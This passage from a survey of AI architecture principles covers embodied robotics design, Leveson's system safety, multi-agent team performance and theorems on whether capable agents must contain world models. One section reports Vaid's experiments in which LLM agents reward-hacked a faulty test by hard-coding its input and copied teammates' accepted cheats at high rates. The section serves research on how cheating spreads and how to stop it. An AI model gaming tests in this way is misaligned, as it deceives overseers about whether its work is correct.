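To show that a part P is necessary, they would have to prove a statement of this form:

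for every architecture A, if some agent that implements A is generally intelligent, then A contains P.

The framework cannot yet express all of this, because "generally intelligent" describes how an agent performs in a range of environments, which the framework does not yet include. De los Riscos and colleagues have also withdrawn their first formal definitions of an architecture's properties and plan to replace them.

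"Contains" also needs a strict definition. If any translation from P into A counts, nearly every architecture will contain P, and the result will rule out very little. The physical symbol system hypothesis had the same weakness when people read it loosely enough to include every digital computer.

Neural networks generally don't meet one of the framework's conditions, so a theorem about every architecture in the framework would currently leave out the most capable systems that exist. A simple reinforcement learner can keep a table with a value for each action in each situation. If turning left at one junction proves to be a mistake, the learner lowers one entry. A neural network that stores the same values has to change its parameters, which usually shifts the values for other junctions too. The framework requires the two changes to match exactly. De los Riscos and colleagues suggest allowing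 approximate matches but have not worked out how.

Many of the desired theorems have been outlined but not yet proved. One is that two valid agents combine into a valid agent of the joined architecture if their constraints are compatible. That condition is important in the example of the two heating controllers, because each works alone and the difficulty is in determining whether they are compatible in the same room.

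Another planned theorem is that AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, does not divide into independent modules. The theorem's premise is that AIXI chooses actions through one calculation in which everything depends on everything else, so the conclusion is not very surprising. A proof would still matter for the component view, because it would mean that an ideal general intelligence does not need independent parts. Any argument that real machines need them would then have to rest on their limited time, memory or computing power, as Simon's and Goertzel's arguments do.

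One long-term aim of De los Riscos and colleagues is to identify principles that are necessary or sufficient for general intelligence. Other researchers have started from performance instead and proved that agents capable enough at certain tasks must contain a world model somewhere in the system.

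## Principles about the behaviour of the whole

System-level principles avoid the disagreement over parts, because machines with nothing in common inside can follow the same ones. The most developed set comes from robotics. In *New Robotics* (2005), Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard proposed 13 principles for building machines that adapt to their surroundings. Like Brooks, they wanted to work with whole robots in the real world, but they treated the robot's body as part of the design problem, along with its program. They thought verbal theories were too vague, and differential equations were better for analysing a robot than for designing one. They offered their principles as a compromise between the two, and hoped other researchers would revise them.

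### Thirteen principles for machines with bodies

Five of the principles are about how researchers should proceed, and eight are about the agent itself.

| Subject | Principle | Advice to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| How to proceed | Synthetic methodology | Build a model or robot of a behaviour in order to understand it |
| How to proceed | Emergence | Let behaviour arise from interaction with the environment |
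| How to proceed | Diversity and compliance | Exploit the fixed features of the surroundings, but keep a wide range of behaviour |
| How to proceed | Time perspectives | Explain behaviour by the present moment, by learning and by evolution |
| How to proceed | Frame of reference | Keep the agent's, the observer's and the designer's views apart |
| The agent | Three constituents | Design the agent together with its environment and tasks |
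| The agent | Complete agent | Build agents that have bodies, sense the world for themselves and can keep themselves going |
| The agent | Parallel, loosely coupled processes | Run many processes at once and coordinate them largely through the environment |
| The agent | Sensory-motor coordination | Let the agent act in ways that produce useful sensory input |
| The agent | Cheap design | Use physics and the surroundings to keep the design simple |
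| The agent | Redundancy | Give different subsystems overlapping abilities |
| The agent | Ecological balance | Match senses, movement and control to one another, and divide the work between body and control |
| The agent | Value | Give the agent a way to tell good results from bad ones |

Pfeifer and colleagues treat emergence as a matter of degree. The less directly the designer specifies a behaviour, the more emergent it is. An engineer who wants a robot to walk could program the angle of every joint at every moment, which leaves almost nothing to emerge. Walking is more emergent if the engineer chooses springs for the legs and a rhythm for the motors, and lets the steps result from how the feet meet the ground. It is more emergent still if the engineer writes only the rules of a simulated evolution that produces both the body and its controller. Pfeifer and colleagues recommend leaving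 more to emergence because they expect it to make robots more adaptive and robust.

The frame-of-reference principle helps builders avoid misreading the behaviour of the system they have built. Part of the principle is that complicated behaviour doesn't imply a complicated mechanism. Herbert Simon's example was an ant crossing a beach. Its path twists so much that a drawing of it might suggest an elaborate planner, but the ant may simply be heading home and going round obstacles, in which case most of the complexity is in the beach.

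A four-legged robot called Puppy is a mechanical example. Motors at its hips and shoulders swing the legs back and forth, and the robot has no sensors for tilt or for contact between its feet and the ground. Springs in the legs, a flexible spine and gravity turn this swinging into a run in which all four feet sometimes leave the ground. The operator can vary the speed between 20 and 50 centimetres a second just by changing the delay between the front and back legs. Someone watching might well assume that the robot was constantly correcting its balance.

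Cheap design means using physics and the surroundings to keep a machine simple. The best-known examples are passive dynamic walkers, which Tad McGeer pioneered. They have no motors or computer, and walk down a gentle slope because gravity swings their legs like pendulums. A version by Steve Collins has wide feet that limit sideways movement, soft heels that steady each landing, and arms that swing to counter the body's twisting and leaning. Honda's engineers instead recorded human movements and programmed their humanoid robot to reproduce them, which required extremely complex control and used energy inefficiently.

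The principle of ecological balance is that the complexity of an agent's senses, movement and control should match, given its task. A robot that can only stop or go forward, for instance, gains little from a superb camera. The principle also holds that builders should divide the work sensibly between the body's shape, its materials and its control system. The facets of a housefly's eye, for example, are packed more densely towards the front. This compensates for the way things to the side sweep across the fly's view faster than things ahead when it travels in a straight line, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit can serve the whole eye.

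For Pfeifer and colleagues, redundancy includes overlap between parts that depend on different physical processes, as well as spare copies of the same part. A camera and a sense of touch both give a robot information about space, but the same problem is unlikely to disable both. The robot can therefore still find its way by touch when the lights go out, which it could not do with ten cameras alone.

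### What designing for emergence asks of a builder

A builder who designs for emergence chooses the starting conditions and a process of learning or evolution, and gives up direct control over the outcome. Bongard's "block pushers" were an extreme case. Each simulated creature began as a single cell with a string of random numbers for genes, which controlled how the cell grew, divided, and added joints, sensors and nerve connections. The computer measured how far each grown creature could push a large block, and the best pushers supplied the genes for later generations.

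Bongard chose the growth rules, the simulated physics and the score, but none of the bodies. Later generations grew larger, which helped them push, and some pushed with tentacles that had first evolved for moving around. Cells specialised, and some genes came to control many others.

This way of working moves the builder's effort to the score and the environment, where mistakes are harder to see. A score based only on how far a block is pushed leaves out everything else the builder might care about, such as not crushing the block. Leaving more of the design open also makes the search harder. Lipson and Pollack limited their simulated evolution to robots made of rods and joints, which kept the number of possible bodies manageable. Bongard built bodies from many small spheres to allow almost any shape, and then needed the growth rules to make the search feasible.

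Language model developers work in much the same way, since most of a model's abilities come from training. By that measure, they have followed the emergence principle further than most roboticists. Their experience supports the claim that emergence can produce adaptable systems, but Honda's robot is evidence that other methods can too. Its movements were largely programmed, yet it could climb stairs, push a cart and open doors, while the passive walker could only walk downhill.

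The design principle "aim for emergence" gives only modest guidance because it doesn't specify how much of the behaviour to leave open. Programming every joint angle clearly violates it, but most real designs specify some of the behaviour and leave the rest open. A builder can roughly check how directly the design choices specify the behaviour, but can't tell from this whether the behaviour will be good.

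### Other environments and systems without bodies

A machine that depends on its surroundings may fail when they change. The passive walker works only on slopes at certain angles, a niche that Pfeifer and Gómez (2005), in *Interacting with the real world*, call "extremely narrow". Puppy has a similar weakness, since its running depends on low friction between its feet and the floor.

This is a serious problem for AGI, which has to cope with the unforeseen. Pfeifer and colleagues accept that cheap design involves a trade-off, and suggest adding redundancy to make such machines more adaptive. They also point out that the forward swing of a walking person's leg is largely passive, so people exploit physics too, yet they are not confined to one slope. Engineers at Delft added simple air-powered muscles to a robot called Mike and kept much of the passive walker's efficiency.

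These examples suggest a narrower rule, that a design should exploit only features that will be present wherever the machine goes. A robot on Earth can rely on gravity but not on the angle of one ramp. The builder still has to know which features are permanent, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no method can determine this without assumptions about the world.

Pfeifer and colleagues said that their principles hold only for systems with bodies and cannot apply to traditional symbol-processing programs. Language models have no bodies but are not traditional symbol-processing programs either, and some of the principles suit them better than others.

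The frame-of-reference principle applies well to language models. A model's output can be complicated because the human writing it learned from is complicated, much as the ant's path reflects the beach. The advice to design an agent together with its environment and tasks also applies well, given how much GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around it. Redundancy applies too, if "different physical processes" is replaced with "different ways of going wrong". Two copies of one model that check each other's work will tend to make the same mistakes, much as two cameras both fail in the dark.

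Little of cheap design or ecological balance applies to a text model, which has no springs, muscles or heels. Sensory-motor coordination does apply to an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, because its actions produce its input. It doesn't apply to a model in pretraining, which reads text that other people chose. Pfeifer and colleagues made the much stronger claim that builders should understand all intelligent behaviour, including memory and categorisation, as sensory-motor coordination. They also suspected that basic bodily skills provide a foundation even for abstract mathematics. Language models now do advanced mathematics without a body, although they learned from people who had one.

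The principles, though numerous, were also not thoroughly tested. Pfeifer and colleagues described their examples as mostly qualitative and left open whether their methods could produce creatures with many behaviours in varied environments. Their robots are good evidence that a body can simplify the control of walking and pushing, but these tasks require much less than general intelligence.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

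Engineers have a better-tested principle for the safety of whole systems. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that safety is a property of a whole system and never of a part alone. It makes no sense to ask whether a valve is safe without describing the plant it is in. Leveson therefore calls safety "emergent", in the same sense that a car's stopping distance is emergent.

Her argument depends on separating safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that leaks poison into a river is unsafe, even if it reliably produces exactly what it should. Reliable parts can make an unsafe system if their specifications interact badly, and a system with unreliable parts can be safe if it stops harmlessly when they fail.

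NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is one of Leveson's main cases. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives the details. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but the most likely sequence is this:

1. The lander unfolded its three legs during the descent. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground.
2. The jolt of unfolding produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it normally would.
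3. The software recorded the signal as a landing.
4. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to use the sensor data and shut down the engines. It had to act fast, because the lander could tip over if the engines ran for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown.
5. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres a second, or about 80 kilometres an hour.

The legs and sensors worked normally, and the software turned off the engines when it received the signal that its designers had been told meant landing. Leveson therefore says that no component failed, but that depends on which requirements one counts. The flight software was supposed to guard against premature touchdown signals, so one could say that it failed. But its developers had no description of the false signal from the legs, and testing each part against its own detailed specification would not have revealed the problem.

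Leveson instead proposes starting from the losses that people want to prevent and constraining how the parts may interact. For the lander, one constraint would be that the engines must stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. Engineers would then have to ask what could turn the engines off early, which would lead them to the leg sensors.

The principle applies to nearly any engineered system, and it rules out the common practice of certifying a system as safe because its parts passed their tests. Checking that a set of constraints is complete is harder, especially for an AGI that may act in situations nobody has considered. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) respond to a similar worry by arguing that engineers can limit the damage from an accident without predicting every cause. A ship can carry lifeboats without anyone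 knowing why it might sink. This approach helps if the people responsible know roughly what the damage would look like.

Leveson's work also identifies limits to the redundancy principle. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its main guidance computer received an unexpected value and shut itself down, as designed. The backup received the same value and also shut down, and the rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight. This supports Pfeifer and colleagues' view that duplicates alone are not enough. But extra safety equipment can cause accidents even when it isn't a duplicate. Dulac and colleagues describe a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant. They generally prefer to simplify systems and weaken the links between parts. Air traffic controllers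 do this by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving plenty of space between aircraft, which gives them time to correct a mistake.

### How the arrangement of agents changes performance

Developers now build systems from many AI agents, and these give researchers a way to study the behaviour of a whole while keeping the parts the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

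- a single agent
- an independent team, whose members work separately before a program joins their answers without checking them
- a centralised team, in which one agent hands out the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debate as equals
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct discussion between members

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, except for one model that was no longer available for two of the sets. This gave 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

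| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with an independent team | Relative change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

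Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%), but this average combines very large gains and losses. Financial analysis divides up well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft often takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could do both instantly, and the team used up its budget on messages.

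Errors also spread differently depending on how a team is organised. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that mistakes grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, where a coordinator could catch them. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, error growth no longer significantly predicted performance overall.

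They also fitted a formula that predicts success from the task, the model and the arrangement. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting success rates on a kind of task left out of the fitting.

The paper's main rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The statistical support for this is weaker than the paper suggests. Unsurprisingly, systems do better on tasks that suit a single agent, and this was the result that held up best in the paper's checks. But the rule depends on a separate effect, that adding agents helps less on such tasks, and the evidence for that was only suggestive after correcting for the number of effects tested. Office work is also a partial exception, since decentralised teams did about 6% better than a single agent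 that already succeeded 63% of the time.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more worrying effect of putting agents together. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

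Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record, which showed their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also included a statement that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. That statement alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they had no teammates' work to look at. In a later experiment, Vaid changed only the record by adding one accepted cheat, and cheating rose from 44% to 96%. This is a fairer measure of teammates' influence, and the effect is still very large.

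Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. Its acceptance may work as permission, or it may show agents a method that passes. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat, so having a working method seems to matter too.

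Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings work better before a cheat is marked as accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no label on the cheat, and 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

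The experiments closely match Leveson's argument. The automatic check worked as designed, accepting code that passed the visible tests, and testing each agent alone would have found few cheats. The problem came from showing the check's verdict to other agents. Vaid's remedy, that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, is also a constraint on an interaction.

### Principles or regularities of current models

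Vaid's results are a clear exception to the inference that a group of agents will follow a rule if each agent follows it alone, and one such exception is enough to reject it. The Mars lander and the two heating controllers that share a room are also exceptions, and none of these cases depends on how language models work. Testing the whole group as well as its members is therefore a reasonable design principle for any system of interacting agents, including ones much more capable than today's.

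The claim that agents copy accepted cheats is much less general. The first 14 of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all 17 used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating spread in a different setting, even from small open models to stronger private ones. But Vaid notes that in their study an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cheating can clearly spread between many current models, but how readily it spreads depends on the model and the setting, so better training might remove this tendency.

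Some of Kim and colleagues' findings seem to apply more generally than others. The reason for their advice to divide a task only if its parts are fairly independent applies to any agents that have limited resources and need a lot of them to communicate. Steps that have to happen in order cannot happen at the same time, and every message uses resources that an agent could have used for the task. This is close to Simon's point about nearly decomposable systems. The advice would matter less if agents could share their internal states using few resources instead of writing messages, a possibility that Kim and colleagues mention.

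Their numbers have no such reason behind them. They concluded that budgets become too thin beyond three or four agents, but in their own tests one Google model did best in teams of seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development each agent used the fewest tokens with about eight agents, although token use doesn't measure success. There is no sign of a single best team size across models and tasks, and the 45% threshold may also depend on the model and task.

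Builders can still use such numbers if they measure them again for each new model. They could repeat Vaid's basic test fairly easily by planting one accepted cheat in a shared record and counting how many agents copy it.

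## What a capable agent must contain

A selection theorem is a proof that any agent that performs well enough on given tasks must have a certain internal structure. The name refers to processes such as training and evolution, which select agents for what they can do. If agents cannot perform well without some structure, every process that produces capable agents will also produce that structure, even if nobody planned it. Builders could then know something about the internal structure of every AGI without first agreeing on a list of parts.

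*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contrasts selection theorems with classical results in control theory, which show that an ideal agent *can* work by keeping track of what it believes about the world. Those results leave open the possibility that some other agent could do equally well without such beliefs, which a selection theorem has to rule out.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

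The good regulator theorem was an early attempt to show what a capable agent must contain. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anyone who builds a successful regulator must also build a model of the system it regulates. An engineer designing a traffic controller for an airport could therefore start by modelling the airport, without worrying that the work might be wasted. Conant and Ashby also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

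Their proof establishes much less. It describes a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

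The best regulator, meaning the one that minimizes the entropy of outcomes, can follow a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state. If it sometimes opened a valve and sometimes closed it in the same state, and this led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by more often choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. So all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them and do just as well.

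Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system. But as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the rule may assign the same response to every state. If keeping a valve shut produces the same water level whatever the weather, a regulator that never opens it is perfect, and its "model" of the weather contains no information about it. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a heater that always keeps a room at 5 degrees scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20.

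In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" in mathematics, because people normally take making a model to mean reconstructing a system's variables internally. Another forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the theorem correct but trivial. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* treats it as debatable whether the paper shows what its title claims. Conant and Ashby acknowledged part of the problem, writing that "model" has so many meanings that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition. They also accepted that a needlessly complicated regulator can succeed without being a model.

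### Repairs to the theorem

Several people have tried to prove something closer to the title. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the state and the response completely determine the outcome. In Wentworth's version, the regulator first receives information about the system, can keep only a limited summary of it, and later learns which of many goals to pursue. It therefore has to keep whatever any of the goals might require. If the goals are varied enough, the smallest sufficient summary is a real model of the system.

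*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means for a regulator to have a model. A regulator has one if an observer can interpret its state as a belief about the world that updates correctly. For example, suppose a car park must never hold more than 100 cars. A counter at the barrier goes up when a car enters and down when one leaves, and the barrier stays shut when the count is 100. If the counter starts out correct, it stays correct, so the car park never overfills. An observer can interpret a reading of 60 as the belief that 60 cars are inside, and this belief changes as it should whenever a car enters or leaves. The paper proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator in this way, at least in a world without randomness.

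The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows beliefs to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject the conclusion that designers should always start by building a model. Their theorem offers almost no guidance for design because it doesn't rule out any design that works.

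Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. A regulator is good if it makes the record of what happens simpler than it would have been without regulation. Let Δ be the number of bits it saves, and let M be the number of bits of information that the regulator's program shares with the world's program. Assuming that shorter programs are more probable, Ruffini proves that any particular world and regulator that could have produced the record satisfy

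probability of the pair ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit, so a shortfall of ten bits lowers it about a thousandfold. A regulator that succeeds without sharing information with its world is therefore improbable, but not impossible. A builder could not check a design against this result exactly, because no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

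### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a narrower but much firmer result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. To cancel a certain kind of disturbance perfectly, and to keep doing so when the machine differs slightly from its specification, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Suppose a car's cruise control has to hold 100 km/h on a long hill that would slow the car by 10 km/h. For every 1 km/h below the target, the controller adds enough throttle to recover 4 km/h. The car settles at 98 km/h, where an error of 2 km/h produces 8 km/h of correction. It cannot settle at 100, because with no error there would be no correction. A stronger response would shrink the error without removing it.

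Engineers solve this by making the controller add up the error over time. The total grows until the car reaches 100 km/h, then stays at the value needed to hold that speed on the hill. A steady hill is a constant disturbance, and the controller now contains a total that also stays constant when there is no error. To cancel waves that rock a ship at a regular rate, a controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

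The internal model principle rules out many designs, and an engineer can check a controller against it, but its scope is small. Ruffini notes that the classical version holds for linear systems that don't change over time, and that nonlinear systems need further conditions. The internal model also covers only the disturbance, so the cruise control contains a model of a constant push but no information about roads.

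### Many goals instead of one

A thermostat or a cruise control has a single goal, and a fixed rule can be enough for that. Richens and colleagues instead consider an agent that accepts many different goals, which is closer to an AGI. They place it in a simple kind of world:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- Each action in each state leads to the next state with a fixed probability, P.
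- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error. The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a competent robot will look for the engineer, so its choice gives information about how likely the repair is to succeed.

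Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. An agent with a failure rate of δ achieves every goal up to depth *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

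### Either-or questions

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens with probability P when the robot pushes it and then swings shut. An overseer who doesn't know P gives the robot this goal, with some number in place of *k*:

*Either raise your left arm, and then push the door 25 times so that it opens at most* k *times, or raise your right arm, and then push it 25 times so that it opens more than* k *times.*

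The robot cannot influence how often the door opens. Its only useful decision is which arm to raise, and it should raise the one that goes with the more likely result. The goal has a depth of 51, made up of the first action and two sub-goals for each of the 25 attempts. One sub-goal is to reach the door and push it, and the other is to get the required result.

If P is 0.6, the chances are as follows.

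| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 27% | 73% | Right arm |
| 14 | 41% | 59% | Right arm |
| 15 | 58% | 42% | Left arm |
| 16 | 73% | 27% | Left arm |

A perfect robot changes arms at *k* = 15. The overseer divides 15 by 25 and gets 0.6. The overseer only has to see which arm the robot raises, and never sees it push the door.

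An imperfect robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose any option at least half as likely to succeed as the best one. It can therefore choose wrongly at *k* = 14 or 15, where the chances are close, but not at 13 or 16. It will switch arms somewhere from 14 to 16, so the overseer's estimate will be between 0.56 and 0.64.

### How accurate the extracted model is

For any P, depth and failure rate, Richens and colleagues prove that

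error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| P | Depth *n* | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.02 |

If P = 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of depth 51 must contain information that places P between 0.4 and 0.6, an error of at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the error can be as large as 0.2. The limit falls back to 0.1 if the agent maintains that rate on goals four times as long. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain an accurate world model if it maintains this rate on very long goals.

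In the last row, the error of 0.02 is small, but it is twice the true probability of 0.01. An agent could therefore treat this event as impossible and still do well on goals of depth 51. Only agents with longer goals need to know about events this rare.

### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The formula gives no limit for goals of depth 1, which an agent must achieve with its very next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at these goals and its choices may still reveal nothing about the size of any probability, so the missing limit is not just a weakness of their method.

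If the robot stands between two doors and can try only one, it needs to know only which is more likely to open. It will choose the left door whether the probabilities for left and right are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

A longer goal can force the robot to compare different sorts of events, such as ten openings in 25 attempts against fifteen. It then needs the actual numbers, not just a ranking of the doors. This helps explain why Brooks's insect-like robots did so well without a world model. They had a few fixed behaviours and never had to choose between long, unfamiliar plans.

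### An experiment in a small world

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

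Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average, which is encouraging for its use on real systems.

According to the paper's appendix, each agent in the experiment estimated a world model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no direct access to that model, but it was still recovering something the researchers had built in, so the experiment doesn't show that training without an explicit model produces one. Deeper questions added little accuracy. At a depth setting of 600, the error for the most experienced agents was still 0.031, probably because their own models were no more accurate.

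### Agents that act at random

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is there because a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. It would then achieve at least half the best possible success rate on any either-or question, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

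Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle. The goal "at most 12 openings in 25 attempts" covers almost 17 million different sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two acceptable sequences, such as "the door opens five times in a row, or it stays shut three times in a row". If P is 0.6, a perfect agent will aim for the five openings, because 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4³ is 0.064. If the overseer asks for six openings instead of five, the agent will aim for the three failures. These two choices show that P is between 0.59 and 0.62. Agents with much narrower abilities than the original theorem required must therefore also contain a world model.

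### Agents that cannot see everything

Cifuentes proves that the result still holds if the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the real states. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door 25 times, and nothing penalises it for taking a long time. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal, but its only important decision is still which arm to raise, and for that it has to know P.

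Cifuentes acknowledges how artificial this is. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi avoids the first problem by testing the agent with bets on whether it will observe a certain result after a certain series of actions. Nayebi requires good performance only on average over the tests, whereas Richens and colleagues set a limit for every goal. Suppose one side of every bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that averages 15% below the best possible success rate must be choosing the less likely side in one bet out of five. Close bets reveal very little, because an agent that always chooses the wrong side when the chances are 51% and 49% falls only about 4% below the best possible rate.

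A single bet shows only which result the agent treats as more likely. Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on a result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery treats the result as between 70% and 80% likely.

### Memory and modularity

Nayebi's bets also lead to a theorem about memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A robot that remembers how it arrived can win 80% of its bets in both. A robot that doesn't remember has to bet the same way in both, so if it wins 80% of its bets in one, it wins only 20% in the other. That is 75% below the best possible rate in the second corridor, and an average loss of 37.5% across the two. Any robot with a smaller average loss must have something in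 its memory that distinguishes the corridors.

This theorem makes the principle "give the system a memory" more specific. The memory must keep every difference in the past that would reverse a confident bet on the tests.

The same reasoning applies to lasting conditions. If a passage is usually clear at night and blocked by day, but looks the same from behind a closed door, the robot has to keep track of whether it is day or night. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but doesn't claim that the agent would feel anything.

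Nayebi also derives what he calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as finding objects and predicting what people will do, a successful agent has to preserve the distinctions that each group requires. A single memory with no separate parts could preserve them all, so the theorem doesn't support the view that an AGI needs a separate part for each ability.

Two successful agents don't need to have the same memory. Nayebi proves that their memories match, apart from how they label things, only if neither keeps distinctions the tests don't need. Large neural networks have plenty of capacity to keep extra distinctions.

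### How far the theorems reach

The theorems apply to any architecture, but only in worlds much simpler than ours. The results of Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes assume that the agent can return to the same state and try again. This is possible for a robot pushing a door, but not for a surgeon operating on a patient. The assumption therefore excludes irreversible actions, where mistakes often matter most.

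The probabilities also have to stay fixed, which excludes cases like the email program whose replies change what customers write. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent would need even more knowledge in more realistic worlds. That is plausible, but their proof doesn't establish it.

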